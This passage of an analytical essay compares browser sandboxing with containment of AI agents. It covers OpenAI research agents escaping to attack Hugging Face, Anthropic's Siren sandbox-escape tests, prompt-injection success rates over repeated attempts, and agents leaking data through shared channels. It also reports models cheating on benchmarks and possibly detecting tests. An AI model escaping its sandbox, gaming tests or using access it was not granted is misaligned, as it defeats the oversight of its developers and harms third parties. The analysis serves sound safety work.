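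A faster switch helps only once someone has decided to use it. In September, a person was looking at the alert after about 18 minutes, but it is unclear how much of the remaining time was spent deciding and how much was spent stopping the job. OpenAI now also stops a job automatically if monitors detect that a model in research has reached the internet, and this change may matter more here.

These limits apply to research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, treats use by the company's own staff as a separate stage. According to 日本時事新聞, a model at that stage can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. After a safety review, OpenAI relies more on the model's training, on classifiers and on monitoring. OpenAI therefore sets the strictest boundary around agents that can do their work with a copy of the web. Agents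 that help run the company get wide access because, like Claude Code on a developer's laptop, they would be much less useful without it.

### Other developers

The Decoder reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents, in which agents escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more cases of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. The number of cases doesn't show how serious each one was, but it makes it unlikely that the problem came only from OpenAI's choice of software or one unusual model.

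According to Constantin, Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations on 9 October, two weeks before OpenAI announced its own change. Google already kept the agents that search Chrome for bugs on machines without general internet access. So the limit is practical for some work, though an agent reading source code needs the web less than one learning to search the web.

### Prepared work or a late safeguard?

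Google had been working on Chrome's Site Isolation for years before Spectre sped it up. The break-in at Hugging Face may likewise have sped up work that OpenAI had already begun.

There is some evidence for this. OpenAI had already invested heavily in chain-of-thought monitoring and mainly had to extend it to more of its research. Before July it also had a service that gave some research agents web content under central controls, which looks like a forerunner of the stored web. It could require small virtual machines the day after it discovered the agents' activity, so it probably had that technology ready. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before it disclosed the break-in, describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing new kinds of failure, then used those failures to design new tests.

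The evidence that OpenAI adopted a basic safeguard only after harm is stronger, at least for the network boundary. Thousands of agents that should have been separate shared a login and a service connected to the internet. Recognising this risk didn't require an unusual discovery, and OpenAI's staff had seen the results by late May. But the company restarted its hacking tests on 7 July with Artifactory still in place, and took training offline only after the second lapse. OpenAI explains in its technical report that the earlier controls balanced security against usefulness, given how it understood the threat at the time. The same is true of most sandboxes, including Chrome's in 2008, but it also means that OpenAI had judged live connections worth the risk.

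OpenAI's monitoring looks like work it had already prepared and then sped up after a shock. OpenAI's August accounts don't describe any plan from before July to take training offline, which would have been comparable to Google's early work on Site Isolation. The offline environment looks more like a safeguard that OpenAI had considered too restrictive until its agents broke into another company and then, two months later, got online again.

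## Who pays for containment and who gains

OpenAI paid for its offline training environment, but much of the benefit goes to companies like Hugging Face that its agents might otherwise attack. Browser vendors, who gave their product away, also spent years on protection that mostly helped other people.

### Search money

Google earns money from Chrome through searches, which go to Google by default. On desktop computers, it usually doesn't have to share that revenue with another browser maker. Such payments for default placement totaled $26.3 billion in 2021, according to the US court that ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a search monopoly.

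Site Isolation was cheap by comparison. Twenty people made most of the code changes over five years. If all 20 had worked on nothing else, and each had cost Google $500,000 a year, they would have cost $50 million in total, about one five-hundredth of those payments. Hundreds of other people also contributed, but even if this guess is ten times too low, Google could easily afford the project.

Mozilla's chief financial officer told the same court in 2025 that about 85% of Firefox's revenue came from its deal with Google, so Google's search business also indirectly funded much of Firefox's site isolation.

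This explains how vendors could pay, but not why they did. Apple could have afforded site isolation more easily than Mozilla but was years slower. Google may have paid for it because it earns money from the web as a whole. If people became afraid to bank or read email in a browser, they would probably search less, and Google would lose more than any single website. Apple earns most of its money from devices, and Microsoft risked annoying its Windows customers whenever a new boundary broke their programs. With so few vendors to compare, though, this is only a plausible explanation.

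### Did browsers compete on security?

Ordinary users gave vendors little reason to compete on security. They notice a crash or a slow page, but not when a browser stops an advertisement from stealing their login cookie. Few phone users had installed a second browser, according to a survey by Britain's competition regulator. Apple left site isolation off by default for years on the Mac, even though switching browsers there is easy.

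Companies were better placed than ordinary users to judge browser security. Google offered Site Isolation to businesses five months before it reached ordinary users, and Microsoft built Application Guard only for businesses. Some vendors may therefore have competed on security for office computers, with everyone else benefiting later. But Google turned Site Isolation on for nearly all desktop users, most of whom had never asked for it, so business demand can't be the whole explanation.

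Vendors also didn't have to buy the extra memory that Site Isolation needed. It raised Chrome's memory use by roughly a tenth, on computers that users had already paid for. Users could look up how much memory Chrome was using, but they had no copy without Site Isolation to compare it with. On cheap phones, where a memory shortage would have been easier to notice, Google isolated fewer sites or none.

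### How Chrome's work reached Edge

Google publishes most of Chrome's code through Chromium, which other companies can use to build browsers. When Microsoft moved Edge to Chromium in 2020, it got a sandbox and Site Isolation without repeating Google's five years of work. Opera, Brave, and newer AI browsers such as Comet and Atlas use the same code.

Sharing the code takes Google little extra work, since it had to write it for Chrome anyway. Google also benefits, because Microsoft and others contribute improvements, and when more browsers use Google's engine, more developers make sure their websites work with it.

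Site isolation became common in large part because Google decided it was worth having, and competitors that built their browsers on Chromium got it by default. They would have had to do extra work to remove it. Mozilla and Apple use other engines, so they had to change their own code.

### When customers want a boundary

Some containment makes an agent more useful. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code greatly reduced the number of permission requests, and a developer who trusts it can leave the agent working unattended instead of approving commands. The customer gets more work done, and Anthropic can sell more model usage.

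Some containment takes away something the customer wanted. A strict list of network destinations may stop the agent from downloading a software package, and a rule that confines a browser agent to one website stops it from comparing prices across sites. Customers can't see the attacks these limits prevent, so a developer who includes them has to explain why the product does less than a competitor's.

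The same boundary can benefit one group and burden another. Cowork's virtual machine means office workers don't have to judge the agent's commands, but it also hides the agent from their employer's security software.

Business customers may not push AI developers towards the strictest boundary. The security teams that questioned Anthropic about Cowork wanted to see what the agent was doing. Employers can also require Claude Code's sandbox on their staff's computers. Both suggest companies want monitoring and control over settings, but it is hard to say how many would refuse to buy an agent without them.

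Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the market does reward safety. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had tried to make safety something AI companies compete on. In the follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he explains that Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and that those companies then often become more interested in that practice.

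He adds that a similar thing happens "sometimes" with customers, a modest claim given his incentive to make a stronger one. This suggests that AI companies compete on safety more for staff than for sales. Researchers who choose an employer for its safety practices may care more about how it trains models than about a coding tool's default settings.

### Cheap machines and expensive settings

The computing needed to isolate an agent isn't very expensive. In 2025 Anthropic charged developers five cents an hour, after a free allowance, for a container in which Claude could run code. The models in the SPIDES tests of browser agents cost several times that per task, so an hour in a container would have added little to the bill. Virtual machines can also start quickly. Amazon designed Firecracker, its open-source software for small virtual machines, to start one in about an eighth of a second.

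The larger expense is enabling the agent to work inside the boundary. Someone has to install the right tools, decide which keys the agent may use and update the list of permitted destinations when a project changes. On a developer's own computer, the customer does much of this work. In browsers, by contrast, Google's engineers fixed the common problems once for everybody.

Shared software removes part of the cost, since a small company no longer has to write a sandbox from scratch. Google released its gVisor sandbox as open source in 2018. Anthropic uses it in claude.ai, and OpenAI has contributed fixes. Anthropic also published the code for Claude Code's sandbox, called the sandbox runtime, so that other companies can use it to contain their own agents.

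A company that adopts the sandbox runtime still has to decide what to allow. Companies that build browsers on Chromium don't have to make that decision, because all their browsers separate the same sites. Anthropic can't supply a list of allowed files and destinations that suits another company's agent, and several of the worst failures in its own products came from permitting too much. I expect shared code to help AI developers adopt sandboxes faster than it helps them choose good settings.

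### Safety work without customers

A developer's internal research systems have no customers to please or annoy. Containment there takes up the developer's engineering time and computing power and slows its research. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, uses about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares two ways a company can free up computing power for safety work. It can give its customers less, or it can take some from the research that makes its models more capable. Taking it from that research gives safety work more time, but customers wait longer for better models. If those models would be very valuable to customers, the company loses less by giving customers a bit less computing power now. Otherwise, it makes sense to cut the research as well.

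In one version of the model, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if nobody slows down, and extra safety work that leaves customers with slower or scarcer service lowers it to 51%. Starting from 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan assumed the starting figures, so the results are not evidence of how dangerous AI is. The model also covers safety research in general, not sandboxes. Still, it shows that a company could do a good deal of safety work without falling behind in research, provided that its customers accept the worse service. A company whose customers can switch to a competitor may not want to risk losing them.

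### Six weeks

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said each company faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole field.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. His main reasons, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, unlike OpenAI's pause in September. Securing weights protects them from theft but does little to contain agents, so the delay is evidence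 about a company's willingness to give up time for safety, not about sandboxes in particular.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks would bring about as much progress as twelve weeks did in 2025.

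Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, 11 days after the company went public. Share prices move for many reasons, particularly so soon after a debut, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. But it is evidence against the idea that they would severely punish any company that slowed down.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the model of AI progress used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can still run smaller experiments and improve existing models, and what they learn will probably make the delayed model better when training starts.

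The estimate measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, not how much safer the next model will be, whether its weights will be harder to steal, or how many sales Anthropic might lose. If six weeks of work prevented a theft, the delay could be well worth it even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later. Because research continues in the meantime, the delay is also a smaller sacrifice than "six weeks" suggests. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs, which outsiders can't easily check.

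Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. A waiting period is closer to containment, because it keeps a new agent away from work that the company wants it to do. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. It uses a model from Lifland's group, so its estimate isn't independent confirmation.

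Anthropic is willing to accept a 60-day wait if the law imposes it on everyone, but only 14 days if it has to wait alone. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already argued that companies racing for market share and investors' money shouldn't police themselves. Google kept releasing new versions of Chrome during the five years that Site Isolation took, so it faced nothing this severe.

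### Who is liable?

Browser vendors mostly avoided legal responsibility for sandbox escapes. Chromium's licence supplies the code "as is" and disclaims liability for damage, and Firefox's has similar terms. Someone who lost money through a browser flaw would probably have asked their bank for a refund before considering suing Google. Vendors built sandboxes anyway, so liability was not necessary for browser containment.

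A disclaimer protects a company best against people who have accepted it. A Claude Code customer has agreed to Anthropic's terms, much as a Chrome user has agreed to Google's. People harmed by an agent that escapes from a research system may have no agreement with its developer that covers the damage, and they had no say in how the developer tested its models.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the July attack. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General argued that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state calls the company a public nuisance and accuses it of making deceptive claims about safety. Public nuisance is an old legal claim that governments have used against polluters, among others. The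 state wants civil penalties and a court order to make OpenAI change its practices.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI may dispute this, but its own account of the early warnings helps the state's case. The state may find it harder to prove that OpenAI should have expected hundreds of agents to attack another company.

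Some members of Congress want to make such cases easier to bring. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). In Europe, a proposed AI Liability Directive never became law. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir 2026) reports renewed calls for liability rules after the recent incidents, as well as debate over harm during testing.

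### Can liability replace demand?

Liability gives developers a financial reason to contain their agents. Suppose a stronger boundary would cost a developer $20 million and lower the chance of a $1 billion accident by five percentage points. It would prevent $50 million of damage on average, so it is worth building. But if other people would bear the damage, the developer saves nothing by building it. Making the developer pay for the damage fixes this without requiring a regulator to work out which sandbox the developer should use. The developer also knows far more about its agents than the people they might harm do.

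Liability works less well for the largest accidents, because a company can't pay more than it has. Lawsuits can also take years, while AI companies make decisions about containment in weeks. If a court asks only whether a developer took reasonable care, it may look at what other developers do, so weak boundaries across the industry could make each company's boundary look reasonable. Victims may also struggle to prove which agent caused the damage, or that a better sandbox would have stopped it.

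Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that AI companies should be responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that following safety regulations shouldn't excuse them. Both think liability isn't enough by itself. Amodei's reasonable-care standard is convenient for Anthropic in one respect, since a careful company would owe nothing even if its agent did serious damage. A stricter rule would make that company pay anyway, giving it a reason to look for precautions that no court would have required.

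Liability would probably add most to developers' incentive to contain research systems, where the damage can fall on strangers and no customer is demanding better containment. It may add less for agents sold to customers, because a customer who turned off the sandbox, or approved the command that deleted their files, would have a weaker claim, and developers can write that into their terms.

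## Engineering differences between web pages and agents

A boundary that contains an AI agent must also leave it useful. Browser engineers had four advantages in building such a boundary for web pages. They could write one set of rules for every page, tell which website each piece of data came from, and withhold almost everything a hostile page would want. A hostile page could also try only the attacks that someone had already written into it. Developers of AI agents lack all four advantages to some degree, much more so for some agents than for others.

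### Permissions that change with the task

Web standards define what a page may do, such as playing sound or asking to use the camera. Because the same standards apply to every page, a browser vendor can decide once that no page may read the user's documents folder, test the rule on popular websites and ship it to everyone.

Agents have no comparable standard. A coding agent that corrects a spelling mistake on Monday needs access to one file. On Tuesday, the same agent may need a key to the company's cloud servers to publish a website for the same person. Its needs can also change during a job, for example when a bug turns out to be in a different project. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that fixed, hand-written access rules quickly become inadequate when plans change like this.

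In practice, agents routinely had either unrestricted access to files or a workflow that kept stopping for approval, according to a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) includes this review among the 39 papers it surveys.

The traditional remedy is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. It means giving a program only the access its current job requires. Zhang and colleagues apply it to agents in a design called AgentSandbox. A permanent agent keeps the user's profile and never deals with outsiders directly. Each task gets a temporary agent, which receives only the data for that task. Suppose the user wants a trip to Paris, and a compromised flight search returns an instruction to pay $500. The temporary agent can't carry it out if it can search for flights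 but has no means of paying.

Browser vendors never had to guess what a page was for, but someone or something still has to work out what each agent's task needs. AgentSandbox assigns this to a component that learns from task outcomes and could make mistakes.

An agent can also keep access it no longer needs. PORTICO, another system in Rashidi's survey, gives agents permissions that expire as soon as a subtask ends. Chrome's designers tolerated a similar problem in 2008, when permission to upload a file lasted until the renderer process ended. But that permission covered only one file the user had just picked, whereas an agent might still have a key to a company's servers.

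Fixed rules suit some agents. The code that Claude runs in claude.ai needs little beyond its own container. In research systems, the developer chooses the tasks and can in principle list what each one requires. OpenAI's spreadsheet task with the unreachable files suggests that some of those lists will be wrong. Fixed rules are hardest to write for coding agents sold to customers, because the developer doesn't know what the customer will ask for.

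### Text without a label

A browser records the address of every document it loads, but a model processes everything in its prompt as one sequence of text. The site-based designs for browser agents therefore have to track origins outside the model.

Zhang and colleagues see an old computer security problem in AI agents. Ordinary computers keep programs and data in the same memory, and attackers have long exploited this by getting a computer to run data as a program. Processor makers eventually added a way to mark parts of memory as data only, but models still have no equivalent.

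Missing labels also cause trouble after a conversation ends. Many agents keep notes for later sessions, and Anthropic warns that an instruction planted in those notes returns every time the agent starts. Browsers also store data for websites, but they file it under the site's address and return it only to that site. A line in an agent's notes may have no label showing that a stranger wrote it.

One partial remedy is to have a second agent read untrusted pages and report only the facts. This works as long as the main agent treats the report as untrusted too. If it trusts the report more than a web page because another of the company's agents wrote it, the second agent has made the attacker's text more persuasive.

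Anthropic ran into the labelling problem while discussing its February 2026 phishing exercise. Staff posted the malicious prompt in the company's Slack as evidence. Someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so an agent might have taken the prompt as an instruction. Staff added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if any agent picked it up.

### Damage through permitted access

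An agent often needs access that could be used to do harm, so its developer can't simply withhold that access. Sophos points out in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that a sandbox won't stop an agent from leaking secrets if the agent legitimately holds them and has an internet connection. The files that left Cowork through Anthropic's own servers are an example. Such leaks are also hard to spot afterwards, because the log shows only a successful request that the agent had permission to make.

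An agent can do things the user didn't ask for even when nobody attacks it. In one study that Rashidi describes, agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%. A user might ask for one bug fix, and the agent might also reorganise a neighbouring file. A rule that lets the agent write to the folder would also allow a damaging change. None of the access-control papers in the survey dealt with this problem.

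The damage can also come later. Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, describes a pattern that Pillar Security documented in July. The agent writes a file in the project folder, which it is allowed to do, and never leaves its sandbox. Later, a trusted program outside the sandbox reads the file and runs a command from it.

Browsers have a milder form of this weakness. A user can download a harmful program and open it, but Windows can warn them first if the file came from the internet. An agent's job is to write files in the project folder, and a developer's tools routinely run those files without a warning.

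A developer can inspect a tool installed on their own computer and keep using the same version, but a tool that runs on someone else's server can change at any time after the developer approves it. Websites change constantly too, but this matters less because browsers are designed to treat them as untrusted.

Since blocking all of these actions would also block the work, some researchers try to make the actions reversible. One system in Rashidi's survey can save or restore an agent's state in less than ten milliseconds. Another system groups actions so that it can undo them together, and its developers report that every rollback in their tests succeeded. Rollback would help a user whose agent has deleted the wrong folder, but it can't take back a sent email or a leaked password.

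### A hundred attempts

When a boundary has to allow an action, the developer relies on the model to refuse harmful uses of it or on a classifier to catch them. These defences usually work, but an attacker can keep trying.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the chance that another succeeds. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1% and the attacker tries 100 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%.

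Anthropic has published results for Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company. Attacks succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on single attempts and around 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to earlier results. The second figure seems oddly low, because 100 independent attempts at a 0.1% success rate would produce at least one success about 9.5% of the time, and adapting ought to help the attacker.

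Rounding alone could explain it. A figure of 0.1% could be anything from 0.05% to just under 0.15%, for which the formula gives 4.9% to 13.9% after 100 attempts.

The attempts also aren't independent. A model that recognises one trick will probably recognise a slight variation of it, so many of the 100 attempts may add little. But an attacker who learns from failures should do better than the formula predicts. Both effects could be present, and they can't be separated using the two published figures.

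This matters a great deal for anyone who wants to know what happens after more than 100 attempts. The following table compares three illustrative assumptions:

| Assumption | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Each attempt has a 0.055% chance of success | 0.055% | 5.4% | 42% |
| Each attempt has a 1-in-75 chance in 7.5% of situations, and no chance in the rest | 0.1% | 5.5% | 7.5% |

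Anthropic's figures fit a uniform 0.055% chance of success per attempt, but they also fit a model that is vulnerable in only a few situations. Over 1,000 attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 42% in the first case and 7.5% in the second. Extrapolating from the published rates could therefore be badly wrong, so a developer who expects persistent attackers has to test more attempts.

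The same arithmetic applies to mistakes no attacker caused. Claude Code's auto mode catches about 83% of what Anthropic calls overeager behaviours before they run. If a long job involved five of them and the classifier's misses were independent, there would be a 61% chance that at least one got through.

A fixed rule fails differently from a trained model because it treats the same request the same way every time. A proxy that blocks every destination not on its list will block the hundredth upload just as it blocked the first, so repeating the request gains an attacker nothing, and further attempts are useful only to search for a gap in the rule. An attack through such a gap can work every time, against everyone who relies on the rule. Once the developer closes the gap, that attack stops working for good, whereas a model trained to resist one wording of a prompt injection may still follow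 another.

Many fixed rules are bad, though. According to Rashidi, the ShellSieve project tested 1,709 denylists (lists of commands an agent may not run) published on GitHub. A language model suggested workarounds, which the researchers checked by running them in a sandbox. Depending on the type of workaround, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile. Denylists are especially weak rules because the author has to think of every dangerous command in advance. With a list of permitted commands, anything the author forgets stays blocked.

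Stricter rules can do much better. The Open Agent Passport, also in Rashidi's survey, checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs. A strict policy cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to zero. Its developers assume that nobody has compromised the checking software, and a strict policy may also block a lot of legitimate work. Rashidi found that all the enforcement systems in the survey assumed that whoever wrote the policy would get it right. Cowork's list of permitted destinations shows that this assumption can fail even when a specialist company writes the policy.

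### Agents that look for a way out

If a hostile web page's attack fails, the page's author has to study the sandbox and devise a new attack. An agent can do this itself while it is running.

Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognise a benchmark and decrypt its answer key. None of this required an attacker, and neither did the much larger escape of OpenAI's research agents. Anthropic doesn't expect the problem to disappear as models improve. More capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding routes that nobody thought to block.

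SandboxEscapeBench, one of the benchmarks Rashidi covers, tests whether agents can escape from containers with known kinds of weakness deliberately built in. Leading models can find and exploit these weaknesses. Anthropic built another evaluation, Siren, to test whether an agent will try to escape during ordinary work.

O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Outside each sandbox they left something that would help with the task, such as a file, a login credential or an imitation internet service. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, explains that the 26 weak sandboxes, which included Docker and gVisor containers and virtual machines, all ran inside a stronger outer sandbox to protect real systems. The instructions never told the model to leave its sandbox or allowed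 it to use anything outside, but they could include a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure.

These combinations produced more than 1,700 scenarios. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that researchers tested six models on all of them, without the safeguards Anthropic includes in its products. The researchers distinguished between reaching outside the sandbox, using what was found there, and using it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed, which they called misaligned use.

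Recent models reached beyond the boundary in a fifth to a third of cases, but misaligned use, in which they used something they had no right to use, was much rarer, at 0.6–1.6%. The rate of misaligned use was 25.8% for the older Claude Mythos 5, according to Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic isn't sure why the newer models improved, but suspects that training on examples of respecting boundaries helped.

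The wording of the instructions mattered more than pressure. Removing the deadlines and warnings changed how often models reached outside by at most 6 percentage points. Removing text that let the model do much as it liked on its computer, or that asked for an exhaustive search and an account of everything it had looked at, lowered the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. This is awkward for developers, because many customers want an agent to search thoroughly.

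Plain instructions also helped. Models were 68–96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox when they were told what kind of sandbox it was and given six rules, one of which was to stop and say so if the task needed something they didn't have. A tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox lowered the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points. With the instructions, the reporting tool and auto mode combined, models reached outside in no more than 3.7% of scenarios, and misaligned use fell to zero for every model except Mythos 5, where it was 0.1%.

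An AI developer can train and instruct the program it is containing. Browser vendors never had this option, since asking a hostile page to stay in its sandbox is pointless. The results also suggest that hiding a sandbox from an agent is a mistake, because the agent can't decide to respect a boundary it doesn't know about. In Cowork's first design, Claude didn't know it was running in a virtual machine.

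Siren can't support Faisal's conclusion that clear rules do more to contain agents than any sandbox, because every sandbox in it had a deliberate flaw. Anthropic says that instructions to stay inside are no substitute for configuring a sandbox properly and fixing its flaws, and that the measured rates don't predict how often agents escape in real use. Such instructions would also probably help less if a prompt injection had already caused the agent to ignore them.

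The models may also have detected that they were being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied how agents may change their behaviour when they detect a test. Its work with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, alerted it to the possibility that a sandboxed agent could gather information about its surroundings. Removing as much detail as possible may not prevent detection, because an unusually empty environment can look like a test.

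### Can a virtual machine hold a capable model?

Security specialists disagree about how far to trust mature isolation software. In May, Anthropic described the isolation software in its own products as dependable. In August, Trail of Bits concluded that an ordinary virtual machine is not enough to contain a model skilled at hacking (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*).

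These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic was describing products in which most agents do ordinary work and few have any reason to attack the virtual machine. Software can be dependable for years under those conditions and still have flaws that a determined attacker would find. OpenAI's tests in October support Trail of Bits, since some of its strongest models escaped their virtual machines when told to try. The escape from Cowork on Macs, two months after Anthropic's post, also began with a flaw in the Linux kernel.

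A virtual machine is probably strong enough to contain an agent that writes reports, and the more likely problem is that someone has given the agent access to too many files. A developer would be unwise to rely on one virtual machine to contain a research model with its safeguards switched off, however mature the software.

Sophos advises customers to prefer agents that run in the cloud, partly because this separates processes and files more strongly than a sandbox on the customer's own computer. Running in the cloud would also keep an escaped agent off the customer's laptop, though the agent might reach the provider's systems.

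Developers have little evidence for deciding how to divide their effort between stronger isolation and narrower permissions. Rashidi found that researchers test each approach against attackers but almost never compare the two on the same benchmark.

### Separate sandboxes, shared messages

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that agents in separate sandboxes can still influence one another through any channel they share. Strengthening each sandbox would not solve this problem. At OpenAI, the shared channel was Artifactory, which the agents had turned into a message board.

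Green also cites evidence from OpenAI that models will spread self-replicating prompt injections. These are instructions that get an agent to pass the same instructions on to other agents, which then do the same. He hadn't seen one outside research.

In April, gVisor's developers (2026) demonstrated an admittedly impractical setup in which three agents, each using a different model, communicated through a chat server. Each agent and the server had its own sandbox. If one agent in this setup reads a hostile web page and repeats a sentence from it in the chat, that sentence enters the other agents' prompts, even though every sandbox is working as intended.

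Web pages can send each other messages, but the browser identifies the origin of each message, and the receiving page's author has decided in advance which messages its code will act on. An agent has to interpret whatever text arrives. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of OpenClaw, notes that agents increasingly communicate with one another through shared channels, and warns of new kinds of failure when agents act on delegated authority.

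Sandboxes are still useful despite Green's argument, since an agent under another's influence can't use access that neither of them has. But the argument does mean that a developer should consider the combined access of agents that can influence each other. Suppose one agent can read customer records but can't reach the internet, and another can browse the web but can't read the records. Each looks safe alone. If they share a chat room, the first can post a record there and the second can send it to a stranger.

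The developer therefore has to judge the two agents' permissions as if they belonged to a single agent, or restrict what the agents can tell each other. Allowing only short, fixed answers such as "yes" or "no" would make leaks much slower, but agents writing a program together usually need to explain things to each other.

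## Reporting and disclosing escapes

Browser vendors can fix only the security holes they know about, so for more than two decades they have given outsiders incentives to report them. AI developers have copied part of this system for the agents they sell, but it hardly covers the agents they run inside their own research systems.

### How a browser flaw becomes public

Most known browser flaws get a CVE number, an identifier in a shared public catalogue of software flaws. Google, Microsoft and a hospital's IT department can use the number to confirm they are talking about the same flaw, and the hospital can use it to check whether its version of the browser contains that flaw. Google publishes every security bug that reaches the stable version of Chrome, including those its own staff find.

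Chrome 156, released on 20 October 2026, included 353 security fixes. For each flaw it lists, Google gives the severity, the affected part of the browser, the person who reported it, the date and any reward. Google paid an outside researcher $10,000 for reporting one of them, a memory error in the Site Isolation code. Google's entry for that flaw doesn't explain how it works, and Google may keep the full report private until most users have the fix. Under an early 2025 version of Google's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, reports normally became public 14 weeks after a fix.

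The dates also show that Google had learned of all six critical flaws in Chrome 156 within the previous 17 days. But it had known about at least four of the high-severity flaws for more than 90 days, and it had found three of those four itself.

AI companies now send in some of the most serious reports. Xinyang Ge, a researcher at Anthropic, reported four of the six critical flaws, and OpenAI's Codex Security reported another.

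### Cheaper bugs, expensive exploits

Google pays outsiders who report flaws in Chrome, and in 2026 it changed the rewards because of AI. By March it was receiving so many reports that it preferred proof that a bug was real to a long explanation. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* describes the new rules that spring, which cut the basic reward for a memory error to $500, with more for flaws that are easier to reach or exploit. Some rewards fell to a tenth of their old size.

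In October Google partly reversed the cuts. Gangwar (2026), in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*, writes that the basic reward rose to $2,000 and that bug reports waiting since the end of April would get the new rates. Rewards for getting into Chrome's more privileged processes remained well below early 2025 levels, except the reward for a complete attack. This comparison is approximate because the categories in the two sets of rules don't match exactly.

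| What the researcher demonstrates | Early 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A memory error in the browser process | Up to $25,000 | $4,000 for a crash or controlled read |
| Control over what the error writes to memory | Up to $90,000 | Up to $20,000 |
| A working attack that escapes the sandbox | Up to $250,000 | Up to $250,000 |

Google evidently still thinks a complete attack is hard to build, but that may not last. *Google pays record $250,000 bounty for AI-assisted Chrome exploit* (Cubbins, 2026) reports that the security company XBOW earned the full amount that same month for an attack its researchers built in six days with an OpenAI model.

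The new prices save Google from paying for hundreds of reports that duplicate its own AI's work. But researchers who find real vulnerabilities and don't have time to build full attacks now earn much less for reporting them, and spyware companies also buy them.

Sorting the reports has become a problem. In October, Google stopped accepting reports about flaws in its open-source products through one of its reward programmes because too many automated submissions were invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs*). Mozilla had already changed its rules, and since March 2026 it has paid only for reports with a test case that reproduces the flaw. It also reserves seven days for its own tools to find a new bug first (Mozilla, 2026, *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026*).

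### Paying for half an attack

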